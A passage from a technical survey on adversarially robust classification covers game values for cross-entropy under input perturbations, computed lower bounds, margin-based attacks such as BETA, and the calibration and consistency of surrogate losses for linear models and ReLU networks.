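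García Trillos and García Trillos assign a cost c(x, x′) to the adversary moving an example from x to x′, and the payoff is the expected loss minus the total cost. A hard budget is the special case in which the cost is zero for moves of at most ε and infinite for longer moves.

The theorem for several labels requires the loss to be non-negative and convex in p, and some output to have a finite loss under every label. The cost must be lower semicontinuous, be zero when a point does not move, and satisfy a compactness condition, which the hard budget does in Euclidean space. The theorem for two labels does not require convexity, so it also covers losses such as the ρ-margin loss, which is not convex as a function of the probability.

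### A guaranteed probability for every example

With cross-entropy and a hard budget, the theorem has a simple form. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of at least q_i(x) everywhere the adversary can move an example with label i from x, the loss on that example under attack is at most −ln q_i(x).

Suppose three examples x_1, x_2 and x_3 have different labels and can all be perturbed to the same point z. At z, the classifier must give the first label probability at least q_1(x_1), the second at least q_2(x_2) and the third at least q_3(x_3). The probabilities of all classes at z sum to 1, so q_1(x_1) + q_2(x_2) + q_3(x_3) ≤ 1.

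García Trillos and García Trillos proved that the learner faces no other restriction. The value of the game is the infimum of

−Σ_i ∫ ln q_i(x) dP_i(x)

over positive continuous functions q_1, …, q_K for which **the guarantees of any examples with different labels add up to at most 1 whenever the ε-balls around these examples share a point**.

For example, suppose that each of three classes sits at a single point, with masses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that all three can reach one common point. The learner minimizes −0.5 ln q_1 − 0.3 ln q_2 − 0.2 ln q_3 subject to q_1 + q_2 + q_3 ≤ 1. The best guarantees equal the masses, and the value is the entropy of the label:

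0.5 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 1.609 ≈ 1.030 nats.

The constant output (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) achieves this value, and the adversary forces it by moving everything to the common point.

For the zero-one loss, the constraints stay the same, but the learner minimizes 1 − 0.5q_1 − 0.3q_2 − 0.2q_3. Setting q_1 = 1 and q_2 = q_3 = 0 gives the minimum value, 0.5.

The zero-one value V_01 implies a lower bound on the cross-entropy value V_CE. Since −ln is convex, the average of −ln q is at least −ln of the average of q. The average of q is at most 1 − V_01, so V_CE ≥ −ln(1 − V_01). The table compares this bound with the exact value of V_CE for the same three masses at different distances from one another.

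| Which ε-balls meet | V_01 | −ln(1 − V_01) | V_CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only those of classes 1 and 2 | 0.3 | 0.357 | 0.529 |
| Every pair, but not all three at one point | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| All three at one point | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.030 |

The zero-one values agree in the last two rows, although the adversary is much stronger when all three classes can meet. The cross-entropy values differ because the loss increases whenever the learner lowers the probability it guarantees to a class. In the third row, guaranteeing each class a probability of 1/2 is optimal. In the Euclidean plane, this case occurs when three points form an equilateral triangle with sides between about 1.73ε and 2ε. It cannot occur in the maximum norm, because boxes that intersect pairwise always share a point.

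### From guarantees to a classifier

For a general loss and cost, let u_i(x) be the most that the learner is willing to lose on an example with label i at x, after subtracting the adversary's cost. Let L(m) be the smallest average loss that any single output can achieve when the labels have probabilities m = (m_1, …, m_K). The learner minimizes Σ_i ∫ u_i dP_i subject to

Σ_i m_i u_i(x_i) ≥ L(m) − Σ_i m_i c(x_i, z)

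for all examples x_1, …, x_K, all probability vectors m and all meeting points z. If the adversary gathers examples at z in the proportions m, then the learner loses at least L(m) on average there, so the promised losses must cover that amount minus the cost of the moves.

For cross-entropy, the best output is m itself, so L(m) is the entropy −Σ m_i ln m_i. Let u_i = −ln q_i. The constraint at a meeting point with no penalty then becomes Σ m_i ln(q_i(x_i)/m_i) ≤ 0 for every m. The left side is largest when m is proportional to the guarantees q_i(x_i), where it equals ln Σ q_i(x_i), so the guarantees must add up to at most 1.

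The proof must show that some classifier meets the promised bounds u_i(x) whenever they satisfy these constraints. At each point z, we need an output whose loss under label i is at most u_i(x) + c(x, z) for every example x with that label. We can treat this as a game in which the learner picks the output and an opponent picks the weights m. The loss is convex in the output, the payoff is linear in m, and both sets of choices are compact, so by a standard minimax theorem the value of the game doesn't depend on who moves first. The constraints then guarantee that a suitable output exists at every z, and a measurable selection theorem lets us choose these outputs so that they form a measurable classifier.

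The adversary gathers tuples of examples, one per label, at the point that minimizes total transport cost, in proportions it chooses. García Trillos and García Trillos used the Fenchel–Rockafellar theorem, as Frank and Niles-Weed did for two labels, to show that the best such plan achieves exactly the learner's minimum. Every such plan is also an ordinary attack, so the game has a value.

If the best promises u_i exist, the optimal output for cross-entropy is a softmax:

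p_i(z) = e^(−s_i(z)) / Σ_j e^(−s_j(z)), where s_i(z) = inf over x of [u_i(x) + c(x, z)]

and x runs over the support of P_i. Under a hard budget, e^(−s_i(z)) is simply the largest guarantee among the examples with label i that can reach z, and it is 0 if there are none. These numbers add up to at most 1, so dividing by their sum never breaks a guarantee.

When all three balls in the example share a point, the formula gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) there. It gives (0.625, 0.375, 0) at a point in only the first two balls, and (1, 0, 0) at a point in only the first. At a point outside every ball, the formula is 0/0 and the classifier can output anything, so the optimal classifier need not be unique.

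García Trillos and García Trillos note that each p_i is Lipschitz with constant 1/τ when the cost is proportional to distance, c(x, z) = d(x, z)/τ. The output is therefore continuous, whereas under a hard budget it jumps at the edges of the balls.

### The adversary maximizes uncertainty

García Trillos and García Trillos also rewrote the value from the adversary's side, for losses that depend only on the probability of the correct label and never increase with it. For cross-entropy, it equals

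1 − inf [ λ(X) + Σ_i KL(P_i′ | λ) + Σ_i C(P_i, P_i′) ],

where the infimum runs over moved class distributions P_i′ and a further positive measure λ with total mass λ(X). C(P_i, P_i′) is the smallest cost of moving P_i onto P_i′, which under a hard budget is 0 inside the Wasserstein-∞ ball and infinite outside it. KL(P_i′ | λ) = ∫ ln(dP_i′/dλ) dP_i′ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P_i′ is from λ. It can be negative here because the two measures need not have the same mass.

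This is a generalized barycenter problem. An ordinary barycenter is a distribution as close as possible to several given ones. Here the adversary tries to make all the classes resemble a common λ while moving them only a little.

For fixed P_i′, the optimal λ is the sum of the P_i′. Apart from the transport cost, the bracket then equals 1 minus the conditional entropy of the label given the moved input. With a hard budget, **the cross-entropy value is the largest conditional entropy of the label that the adversary can achieve by moving the data**. In the three-class example, λ has mass 1 at the common point and the divergences sum to −1.030, so the formula gives 1 − (1 − 1.030) = 1.030. For two labels and the logistic loss, the conditional entropy is ∫ C*_φ(η′) dP′, so the formula agrees with the earlier theorem.

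García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim had derived the corresponding problem for the zero-one loss in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2023). Their problem minimizes the mass of λ plus the transport cost, subject to P_i′ ≤ λ for every class. In the example, the smallest λ that covers masses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at one point has mass 0.5, so the value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The two smaller classes add nothing to this mass, which is why the zero-one value did not change between the last two rows of the table. The cross-entropy problem replaces the constraint with the divergence, a penalty to which every class contributes.

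### What remains open under a hard budget

The two values are equal for both the hard budget and smoother costs. García Trillos and García Trillos also state that some plan is optimal for the adversary.

On the learner's side, they prove that if the best guarantees exist and the pointwise formula gives a Borel function, then that function is an optimal classifier. The formula is automatically measurable when the cost is continuous, but this is not automatic for the hard-budget cost, which jumps from zero to infinity. Both conditions hold for finite samples, because the problem has finitely many unknowns and the classifier is constant on each of finitely many regions bounded by balls. For general distributions with several labels, their theorem does not establish that an optimal cross-entropy classifier exists. Frank and Niles-Weed proved existence for two labels without such conditions, and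 García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim proved it for several labels under the zero-one loss.

Because of the measurability problem from the introduction, García Trillos and García Trillos only sketch why moving whole distributions is equivalent to moving each input to its worst point. In Euclidean space, applying the identity of Frank and Niles-Weed to −ln p_i for each class completes the argument.

### Computed lower bounds

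The value of the game for a data set is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of any network on that data. Computing it for n examples involves n unknowns, one guarantee per example. The constraints are linear, so a linear program gives the zero-one value. Keeping the same constraints but using a logarithmic objective gives the cross-entropy value.

García Trillos and García Trillos also computed values for their α-logarithmic loss, (1 − p_i^(1−α))/(1 − α), where α is between 0 and 1. It equals the zero-one loss at α = 0 and approaches cross-entropy as α tends to 1. The loss never decreases as α rises, so a lower bound computed for a smaller α also holds for cross-entropy. In the example where all three classes meet, the value is about 0.891 at α = 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the zero-one loss and 1.030 for cross-entropy.

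Their first experiment used 20 points from each of three normal distributions in the plane, with means (−2, 2), (2, 2) and (−2, −2) and unit variance. They plotted the values against the Euclidean budget. The curves rise with the budget and with α until every class can reach every other, where the cross-entropy value is ln 3 ≈ 1.099 and the zero-one value is 2/3. At ε = 1, the optimal outputs for the two losses differed by more than 0.1 only near the boundaries between the classes, where those for cross-entropy seemed to favour each point's own label.

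At full confusion, the new bound and the simple inequality above both give ln 3, since −ln(1 − 2/3) = ln 3. When no classes can meet, both bounds are zero. The new bound can therefore improve on the simple one only at intermediate budgets, and any improvement is smaller than a direct comparison of the cross-entropy and zero-one curves suggests.

The second experiment used 50 MNIST images of each of the handwritten digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with Euclidean and maximum-norm budgets and α = 0, 0.75 and 1. There are 6.25 million ways to choose one image from each class, so García Trillos and García Trillos kept only the constraints that involve at most two or at most three classes. Dropping constraints can only lower the computed value, so the result is still a lower bound.

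Limiting the constraints to small sets of classes was found to make little difference at small budgets, but at large budgets it must loosen the bound substantially. Constraints on pairs alone allow a guarantee of 1/2 for every image, so the cross-entropy bound can never exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With constraints on up to three classes, it can never exceed ln 3 ≈ 1.099, while the true value at full confusion is ln 4 ≈ 1.386. Values for cross-entropy with large maximum-norm budgets are missing because the solver did not converge within its iteration limit. Intermediate values of α can still provide bounds in such cases.

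### Estimating the value from a sample

These calculations give the value for a sample of 60 points or 200 images, which is on average lower than the value for the distribution the sample came from. The expected risk of any fixed classifier on a random sample equals its risk on the distribution, but the value for a sample is computed with the best classifier for that sample. The error can be large. For example, if two classes have overlapping normal distributions and ε = 0, no two sampled points coincide, so the value for the sample is zero however much the classes overlap.

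*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) proved central limit theorems for this estimate, but only for the zero-one loss. The theorems also exclude the hard budget, because they assume a cost that is a strictly convex function of the displacement and grows faster than linearly, such as (distance/ε)^r with r > 1. As r increases, the cost tends to zero for moves shorter than ε and to infinity for longer moves.

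Their first theorem is about the value V_n for a sample of n examples. If the best guarantees q_i are unique, then √n (V_n − E[V_n]) converges to a normal distribution whose variance is that of q_Y(X) for a random example X with label Y. This variance is at most 1/4 because the guarantees lie between 0 and 1. By the normal approximation, V_n therefore has a standard deviation of at most about 0.005 with 10,000 examples. The mean of V_n is still biased, and the theorem does not bound the bias.

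Kim and Kwon proved that, for two classes, the guarantees are unique if both classes have densities and connected supports and the optimal attack leaves some mass of at least one class unmatched with the other. If all the mass is matched, the learner can raise all guarantees for one class by a constant and lower those for the other by the same constant. This can change the variance, so the formula does not determine a single limit.

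A second theorem removes the bias by changing the quantity being estimated. When random noise is added to the inputs, the value for the noisy sample is asymptotically normal around the value for the noisy population, which generally differs from the population value without noise.

Kim and Kwon also bounded how much worse the best classifier for a sample of n examples does on the whole distribution than the best classifier overall. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, if the distribution has a finite third moment, the expected gap is at most a constant times n^(−1/d). For images with 784 pixels, halving this bound takes 2^784 times as many examples. If the data is bounded and lies close to a lower-dimensional set, a better bound applies, and its rate depends on the dimension of that set.

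They use an example to explain why they exclude the hard budget. Three equally likely classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move each point by up to 1 in the ℓ1 norm. All three can reach the origin, so the zero-one value is 2/3. If the third point starts any further left, it can no longer meet the others. The zero-one value then drops to 1/3, and the cross-entropy value drops from 1.099 to 0.462. Both values are therefore discontinuous in the positions of the points, so a proof that relies on continuity fails. A limit theorem for a hard budget may still hold, because sampling from three fixed points changes only their frequencies.

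Kim and Kwon leave general losses to future work, so their theorems provide no error bars for the cross-entropy values computed by García Trillos and García Trillos. Kim and Kwon's proofs use guarantees that lie between 0 and 1, but the corresponding quantity for cross-entropy, −ln q, has no upper bound in general.

### Attacks that maximize cross-entropy and miss errors

In practice, a classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. With two labels, the attack that lowers the correct label's probability the most causes an error whenever any attack can, but with three or more labels it may not.

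Suppose the correct label is 1 and the adversary can reach two points, where the classifier's outputs are (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) and (0.45, 0.55, 0). The cross-entropy is −ln 0.40 ≈ 0.916 at the first and −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.799 at the second. An adversary who maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first point, where the classifier is still correct. An evaluation based on this attack would count the example as robust, although the classifier is wrong at the second point.

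The mismatch can occur only when p_min, the lowest probability that the correct label receives anywhere in the ball, is between 1/K and 1/2. If p_min is above 1/2, no point in the ball is an error. If it is below 1/K, some other label must be more probable at the point where the minimum occurs, so the attack has found an error. With ten classes, the inconclusive range corresponds to a cross-entropy between 0.693 and 2.303.

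Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, made this mismatch the basis of a different training method. They argued that the attacker should maximize the margin of the best wrong label, while the learner continues to minimize cross-entropy. If F_j(x) is the network's score for label j before the softmax, the attacker looks for the move h and the wrong label j that maximize

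F_j(x+h) − F_y(x+h), where y is the correct label.

If the maximum is positive, the attack causes an error. Otherwise, no move within the budget does. In the example above, the margins are ln(0.30/0.40) ≈ −0.288 and ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.201, so this attacker chooses the second point. The two players now have different payoffs, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the duality theorem does not give it a value.

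BETA (Best Targeted Attack) increases the margin of each wrong label in turn by gradient steps within the budget, and keeps the perturbed input with the largest margin. BETA-AT training then updates the network to lower the cross-entropy at that input. The guarantee applies to the exact maximum of the margin, which gradient steps on a deep network may not find.

Robey and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. They compared it with standard adversarial training, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to increase the cross-entropy, and with two variants of it, TRADES and MART. The table shows test accuracy in per cent under a 40-step PGD attack and under APGD, a version with automatic step sizes. "Best" is the network from the point in training where it did best on validation data, and "last" is the network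 at the end of training.

| Training method | No attack, last | PGD, best | PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.21 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.42 | 47.76 | 42.92 | 43.34 | 41.33 |
| MART | 77.20 | 48.41 | 41.55 | 45.00 | 42.90 |
| BETA-AT | 85.30 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |

All four methods used ten attack steps during training. At their best points, PGD training and BETA-AT are about equally robust. They differ mainly in robust overfitting, the loss of robust test accuracy late in training, which BETA-AT almost completely avoids. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the attacker's use of cross-entropy. The experiment gives only limited support for this explanation, because BETA-AT takes ten steps towards each of nine wrong labels and so uses about nine times as much computation on its attacks. The amount of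 overfitting measured also depends on the attack used for testing. PGD training loses 6.5 points under the PGD attack but only 1.7 under APGD.

When used for evaluation, BETA came within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, on nine leading robust networks, using far fewer steps. But APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets one wrong label at a time, did at least as well as BETA on all nine with the same number of steps.

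Cross-entropy still gives a guarantee on robustness in the usual game, although Robey and colleagues also claim that replacing the zero-one loss there removes all such guarantees. When a model makes an error, it gives the correct label a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at least ln 2. The adversarial error is therefore at most the adversarial cross-entropy divided by ln 2, and if training drives the adversarial cross-entropy to zero, the error goes to zero too. Their own objective satisfies the same bound and is never larger than the usual one, so it bounds the error at least as tightly. When the classes overlap under attack, such bounds can be useless. In the three-class example, the usual objective gives an upper bound of 1.030/0.693 ≈ 1.49 on the error, which cannot exceed 1 anyway.

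The paper appeared at ICLR 2024, and Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), presents the same argument and algorithm. With two labels, the margin attack and the cross-entropy attack yield the same points, so the new objective equals the old one. The non-zero-sum formulation therefore cannot establish which losses are consistent under attack, even for two labels.

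## Calibration, and why it does not guarantee consistency under attack

Without an adversary, one can decide whether a loss is consistent by checking one input at a time. Several adversarial losses pass the same test, but some of these are still inconsistent when the learner may use only linear classifiers.

### The calibration function

Steinwart gave the test a general form in 2007, in *How to Compare Different Loss Functions and Their Risks*. Let H be the class of score functions available to the learner, and fix an input x whose label is +1 with probability η. Under attack, a score function f has the conditional surrogate risk

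η sup φ(f(x+h)) + (1 − η) sup φ(−f(x+h))

and the conditional error

η sup 1{f(x+h) ≤ 0} + (1 − η) sup 1{f(x+h) > 0},

with all suprema over ‖h‖ ≤ ε. From each quantity, subtract the smallest value that any function in H achieves at the same x and η. The differences are the surrogate excess and the error excess of f at x. The calibration function is

δ(t, η, x) = inf { surrogate excess of f at x : f in H with error excess at least t at x },

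or +∞ if H contains no such f. A loss is **H-calibrated if δ(t, η, x) > 0 for every t > 0, every η and every x**. It is uniformly H-calibrated if, for each t, one positive number lies below δ(t, η, x) for all η and x. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, recommend the non-uniform version because more classes satisfy it and because a loss that fails it also fails the uniform one.

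Calibration is necessary for consistency. If δ(t, η, x) = 0 for some t > 0, then for a distribution with all its mass at x, functions in H can approach the minimal surrogate risk while their error stays at least t above its minimum.

Some authors write "calibrated" where others write "consistent". Here, calibration refers to a single input and consistency to a whole distribution.

### From one input to a distribution

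When ε = 0 and H contains all measurable functions, calibration implies consistency by the argument in the introduction. The average surrogate excess tends to zero, and an error excess of t at x requires a surrogate excess of at least δ(t, η(x), x).

This proof needs the smallest risk over H to equal the average of the smallest conditional risks, a property Steinwart calls minimizability. It can fail under attack because the ε-balls around different inputs overlap. In the two-point example from the introduction, the average surrogate excess for the logistic loss never drops below 0.693, even for a sequence that approaches the minimal risk. Calibration guarantees a small error excess only where the surrogate excess is small, so it gives no information here.

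Minimizability can also fail because H is small, with or without an adversary. For example, a linear classifier uses the same weights for every input, and the best weights for one input may be bad for another.

Calibration implies consistency when minimizability holds. For example, minimizability holds when all inputs lie at finitely many points more than 2ε apart. The ε-balls around these points don't overlap, so a learner that can use any measurable function can choose the scores on each ball separately.

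### All measurable functions

Meunier and colleagues call φ adversarially calibrated at level ε if it passes the test with H equal to all measurable functions. They proved that φ must then be calibrated without an adversary and satisfy C*_φ(1/2) < φ(0), which means that a score of zero does not minimize C_φ(1/2, α). They also proved that these conditions are sufficient if φ is non-increasing and strictly decreasing near zero.

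The case η = 1/2 shows why the second condition is necessary. If a function takes both positive and negative values in the ball around x, the adversary can make it wrong under either label, so its conditional error is 1, while a constant function's is 1/2. If we shrink the function's values towards zero, its conditional surrogate risk tends to φ(0). If φ(0) were the minimum conditional surrogate risk, the surrogate excess would tend to zero while the error excess stayed at 1/2.

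For sufficiency, suppose first that f changes its prediction within the ball. The adversary can find a score of at most zero for a positive example and a score above zero for a negative one, so the loss is at least φ(0) under both labels. The smallest conditional risk is at most C*_φ(1/2) at every η, because C*_φ is concave and symmetric around 1/2. The surrogate excess is therefore at least φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2). If f predicts the less likely label on the whole ball, ordinary calibration bounds the excess away from zero. The argument does not require φ to decrease strictly near zero, so it also covers the ρ-margin loss, which is flat for negative scores.

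The gap φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2) is zero for the hinge, logistic, exponential and sigmoid losses, 0.231 for the shifted sigmoid with τ = 1, and 0.5 for the ρ-margin loss. The first four losses fail the test because their gap is zero, so each is inconsistent under attack on at least one distribution. Every other convex loss also has zero gap and fails for the same reason.

Whether calibrated losses are also consistent remains open when the perturbation balls overlap. Meunier and colleagues made partial progress on shifted odd losses, which include the shifted sigmoid, by proving strong duality and a property close to consistency but weaker.

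### Linear models

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) gave the first calibration analysis of the adversarial error. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama later replaced it with a complete rewrite, *Corrigendum to: Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, which the results below follow.

Bao and colleagues consider inputs in the unit ball, Euclidean perturbations and score functions f(x) = w·x with ‖w‖ = 1. Moving an input by at most ε changes its score by at most ε, so **an example is an error under attack exactly when its margin y·f(x) is at most ε**. For weights of another length, the threshold would be ε‖w‖. They count a score of zero as an error under both labels, which matters here only when the margin is exactly ε.

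They apply φ to the margin of the original input, without taking a supremum over perturbations. This also covers training under attack, because the worst margin in the ball is y·f(x) − ε, and φ(y·f(x) − ε) is φ shifted by ε.

A score between −ε and ε is an error under either label. When both labels are equally likely (η = 1/2), such a score has conditional error 1, while a score further from zero has conditional error 1/2. A calibrated loss must therefore penalize scores near zero more than scores further out. No convex loss φ does this, because convexity makes φ(α) + φ(−α) smallest at zero. So no convex loss is calibrated for linear models. Training under attack does not help, because it shifts the loss, and a shifted convex loss is still convex.

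The logistic loss also has this problem when η is close to 1/2, not just equal to it. At η = 0.6, the score that minimizes its conditional risk is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. If ε = 0.5, the adversary can reverse the prediction under either label, so the conditional error is 1, although 0.4 was possible. The hinge loss fails only at η = 1/2, where every score between −1 and 1 has the same conditional risk.

**A calibration function computed.** The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 is simple enough to work out by hand. Let r = ‖x‖, so that linear functions can give x any score from −r to r, and let η ≥ 1/2. The conditional surrogate risk is 1 − ηα for scores α ≥ 0 and 1 − (1 − η)|α| for negative scores. Its minimum is 1 − ηr, at α = r. The error excess is η if |α| ≤ ε, 2η − 1 if α < −ε, and 0 if α > ε. For r > ε this gives:

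| Error excess t | Scores with at least this excess | δ(t, η, x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 < t ≤ 2η − 1 | α ≤ ε | the smaller of η(r − ε) and (2η − 1)r |
| 2η − 1 < t ≤ η | −ε ≤ α ≤ ε | η(r − ε) |
| t > η | none | +∞ |

For example, with r = 1, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.6, δ is 0.2 for t up to 0.2 and 0.3 for t between 0.2 and 0.6. If r ≤ ε, every linear function fails under both labels, so the error excess is always zero and δ = +∞. The calibration function is positive in all cases, so the loss is calibrated, but not uniformly, because η(r − ε) tends to zero as r approaches ε.

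**Other non-convex losses.** Bao and colleagues give a criterion for losses that are bounded, continuous and non-increasing. They also assume that φ(−α) > φ(α) for ε < α ≤ 1, and that C_φ(η, α) is quasiconcave in α for every η, which means that on any interval of scores it is lowest at an endpoint. Such a loss is calibrated for linear models exactly when

φ(ε) + φ(−ε) > φ(α) + φ(−α) for every α with ε < α ≤ 1.

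The sigmoid fails because the sum is 1 at every score, but any positive shift τ makes it pass. The ρ-margin loss passes exactly when ρ > ε. The ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at a margin of −1 to 0 at a margin of 1, also has a constant sum and fails. Shifting it by τ makes the sum flat near zero and then decreasing. The shifted loss passes only if the decrease starts by ε, which requires τ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The unshifted sigmoid and ramp are standard choices for data with randomly flipped labels, so robustness to label noise and to perturbed inputs requires different losses.

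Convex losses can be calibrated if no input has η too close to 1/2. Massart's noise condition requires |2η(x) − 1| ≥ ξ for almost every x. Bao and colleagues proved that, under this condition, the hinge loss is calibrated for linear models for any ξ > 0, and the logistic loss for ξ > tanh(ε/2). The logistic threshold ensures that the best logistic score is further than ε from zero. At ε = 0.5, it excludes values of η between about 0.378 and 0.622.

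### What the corrigendum changed

The 2020 paper minimized the conditional risk over all functions and inputs together, instead of over functions at the given input. For linear models the two minima differ, because an input of length 0.4 can only have scores between −0.4 and 0.4. The original criterion therefore compared the value of φ(α) + φ(−α) at α = ε only with its value at α = 1.

The ramp loss with τ = 0.5 shows why the original criterion was too weak. The sum is 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 1.25 at 1, so the loss passes. But the sum stays at 1.5 for all scores up to 0.5. For an input of length 0.4 with η = 1/2, every available score therefore has the same conditional risk, 0.75, including the scores that the adversary can reverse, so the loss is not calibrated. Under the correct definition, the range of admissible shifts for the ramp shrank from 0 < τ < 2 to the one given above.

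The more consequential mistake was the claim that calibration always implies consistency. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) refuted it with a counterexample. The corrigendum withdraws the claim, acknowledges the counterexample and describes a full characterization of consistency in adversarially robust learning as an open problem. The theorem that convex losses are not calibrated still holds, with a slightly modified proof. The corrigendum also uses "calibrated" loosely when it reports that Awasthi and colleagues showed that no continuous loss is "calibrated". Their theorem is about consistency, and several continuous losses are calibrated.

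### ReLU functions and neural networks

Awasthi and colleagues extended the calibration results to classes where the adversarial error is no longer a simple threshold on the margin. One class contains the functions max(w·x, 0) + b with ‖w‖ = 1 and |b| ≤ G. Another contains one-layer ReLU networks, which are weighted sums of terms max(w_j·x, 0) with bounded weights. The final version of the paper also covers multilayer networks.

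They proved that the adversarial version of a convex, non-increasing loss φ is not H-calibrated if H contains the zero function and, for at least one input, H also contains a function that is positive on the whole ball around that input and another that is negative on the whole ball. Suppose both labels are equally likely at such an input (η = 1/2). By convexity, the zero function has the smallest conditional surrogate risk, φ(0). They count the zero function as wrong for both labels, so its error excess is 1/2 while its surrogate excess is 0, which gives δ = 0.

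This proof depends on the treatment of zero scores that Meunier and colleagues criticize. If a score of zero counts as a prediction of −1, the zero function is right half of the time and its excess error is zero. The result still holds for networks, because two ReLU units with opposite weights add up to a linear function, which can change sign at x, and scaling it down gives scores of both signs arbitrarily close to zero. Linear models with ‖w‖ = 1 do not include the zero function, so the convexity argument of Bao and colleagues replaces it.

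The adversarial version of the ρ-margin loss is H-calibrated for every symmetric class, meaning every class that contains −f whenever it contains f. Linear models, networks and all measurable functions are examples. This holds because a function that takes both signs in the ball has a loss of 1 under both labels, while a function that is positive on the whole ball has a loss of at most 1 for a negative example and less than 1 for a positive one. Without the supremum over the ball, the ρ-margin loss is calibrated for the class of functions max(w·x, 0) + b exactly when ε < ρ ≤ G, provided that G > 1 + ε.

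An earlier version of the paper used uniform calibration, and the corresponding result required allowing unbounded network weights. The non-uniform definition removed that requirement.

### Calibrated but inconsistent

For linear models with ‖w‖ = 1, Awasthi and colleagues proved that **no continuous loss φ is consistent with the adversarial error on every distribution**, whether or not training includes the attack. Their proof takes inputs in the unit disk, labels them by the sign of w*·x for some fixed w*, and flips each label with a probability that depends on the input. These probabilities are asymmetric, chosen so that w* remains the best linear classifier under attack while any continuous loss leads to a classifier far from w*.

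Their first simulation uses a simpler distribution, and for some losses we can calculate the result exactly. Inputs are uniform on the unit circle, and ε = √2/2 ≈ 0.707. The label is +1 on the right half of the circle and −1 in the lower left quadrant. In the upper left quadrant it is −1 with probability 3/4 and +1 otherwise.

Under attack, a linear classifier whose weight vector w points at an angle t correctly classifies only positive examples within 45° of w and negative examples within 45° of −w. These two arcs make up half of the circle, so the adversarial error is at least 1/2. At t = 45°, one arc is the upper right quadrant, where all labels are +1, and the other is the lower left quadrant, where all labels are −1, so the error is exactly 1/2.

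A different direction minimizes the hinge loss. All scores lie between −1 and 1, so the loss is 1 − y(w·x), and the best w points in the direction of the average of y·x. That average is proportional to (7, 1), so t = arctan(1/7) ≈ 8.1°. The adversarial error at this angle is 0.526.

Since the hinge loss is not calibrated, this is no surprise. But the ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 is calibrated here, because 1 > 0.707, and it has exactly the same minimizer. For scores α between −1 and 1 it equals 1 − (α + |α|)/2, so its risk is

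1 − ½E[y(w·x)] − ½E|w·x|.

The last average is the same for every w because the inputs are uniform on the circle, so only the hinge objective remains. The calibration criterion for linear models concerns the symmetric sum φ(α) + φ(−α), whose average on this distribution does not depend on the classifier.

This failure occurs even without an attack. At ε = 0, the best linear classifier has t = 0 and an error of 6.25%, because it is wrong only on the positive examples in the upper left quadrant. Minimizing the hinge or ρ-margin loss still gives 8.1°, with an error of 9.6%, because the same weight vector has to be used for all inputs. The counterexample therefore refutes the claim that calibration implies consistency for linear models, but it does not show what happens when overlapping balls are the only obstacle.

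On this distribution, including the attack in training helps with the ρ-margin loss but not with the hinge loss. The adversarial ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 is below 1 only for examples that the classifier gets right under attack, and a direct calculation shows that its unique minimum is at 45°. By the theorem, there is another distribution on which minimizing this loss does not minimize the adversarial classification error. The adversarial hinge loss is still minimized at 8.1°, because on these scores the shift only adds a constant to the loss.

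Awasthi and colleagues claim in their abstract that without distributional assumptions "no continuous surrogate loss is consistent in the adversarial setting", but their theorem covers only linear models of norm 1. They also suggest that the lack of calibration may explain why adversarially trained networks are so much less accurate under attack than on ordinary inputs. They do not test this explanation, and another possible cause is that the smallest achievable error is higher under attack than on ordinary inputs.

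### Conditions that restore consistency

Awasthi and colleagues recover consistency by assuming that functions in H can bring the adversarial error down to zero and that some function in H minimizes the surrogate risk over all measurable functions. Any H-calibrated loss φ, applied to the original margins, is then consistent on a distribution that satisfies both assumptions.

The second assumption provides the minimizability required by the classical proof. For a loss without a supremum, the smallest risk over all measurable functions is the average of the smallest conditional risks. If a function in H attains this smallest risk, the same equality holds within H. The first assumption provides minimizability for the error. For linear models, a weaker version of the first assumption is enough, namely that some linear classifier has the same adversarial error as the adversarial Bayes classifier.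 The paper has a similar theorem for losses with a supremum.

A second simulation tests whether the assumption about the surrogate is necessary. The two labels are equally likely, and ε = 0.1. Positive examples are distributed uniformly on a vertical segment from (0.109, 0) up to the unit circle, and negative examples on its reflection through the origin. The vector w = (1, 0) gives every example a margin of 0.109, which exceeds ε, so the smallest possible adversarial error is zero. The table shows the results for each loss in both simulations.

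| Loss | Calibrated for linear models | Circle: angle t | Circle: adversarial error | Segments: angle t | Segments: adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear classifier | – | 45° | 0.500 | 0° | 0 |
| Hinge | no | 8.1° | 0.526 | 77.6° | 0.078 |
| Logistic | no | 8.1° | 0.526 | 76.4° | 0.076 |
| Shifted sigmoid | yes | 7.6° | 0.526 | 77.3° | 0.078 |
| A convex loss that reaches zero risk | no | – | – | 30° | 0.011 |
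| ρ-margin with ρ slightly above ε | yes | – | – | 0° | 0 |

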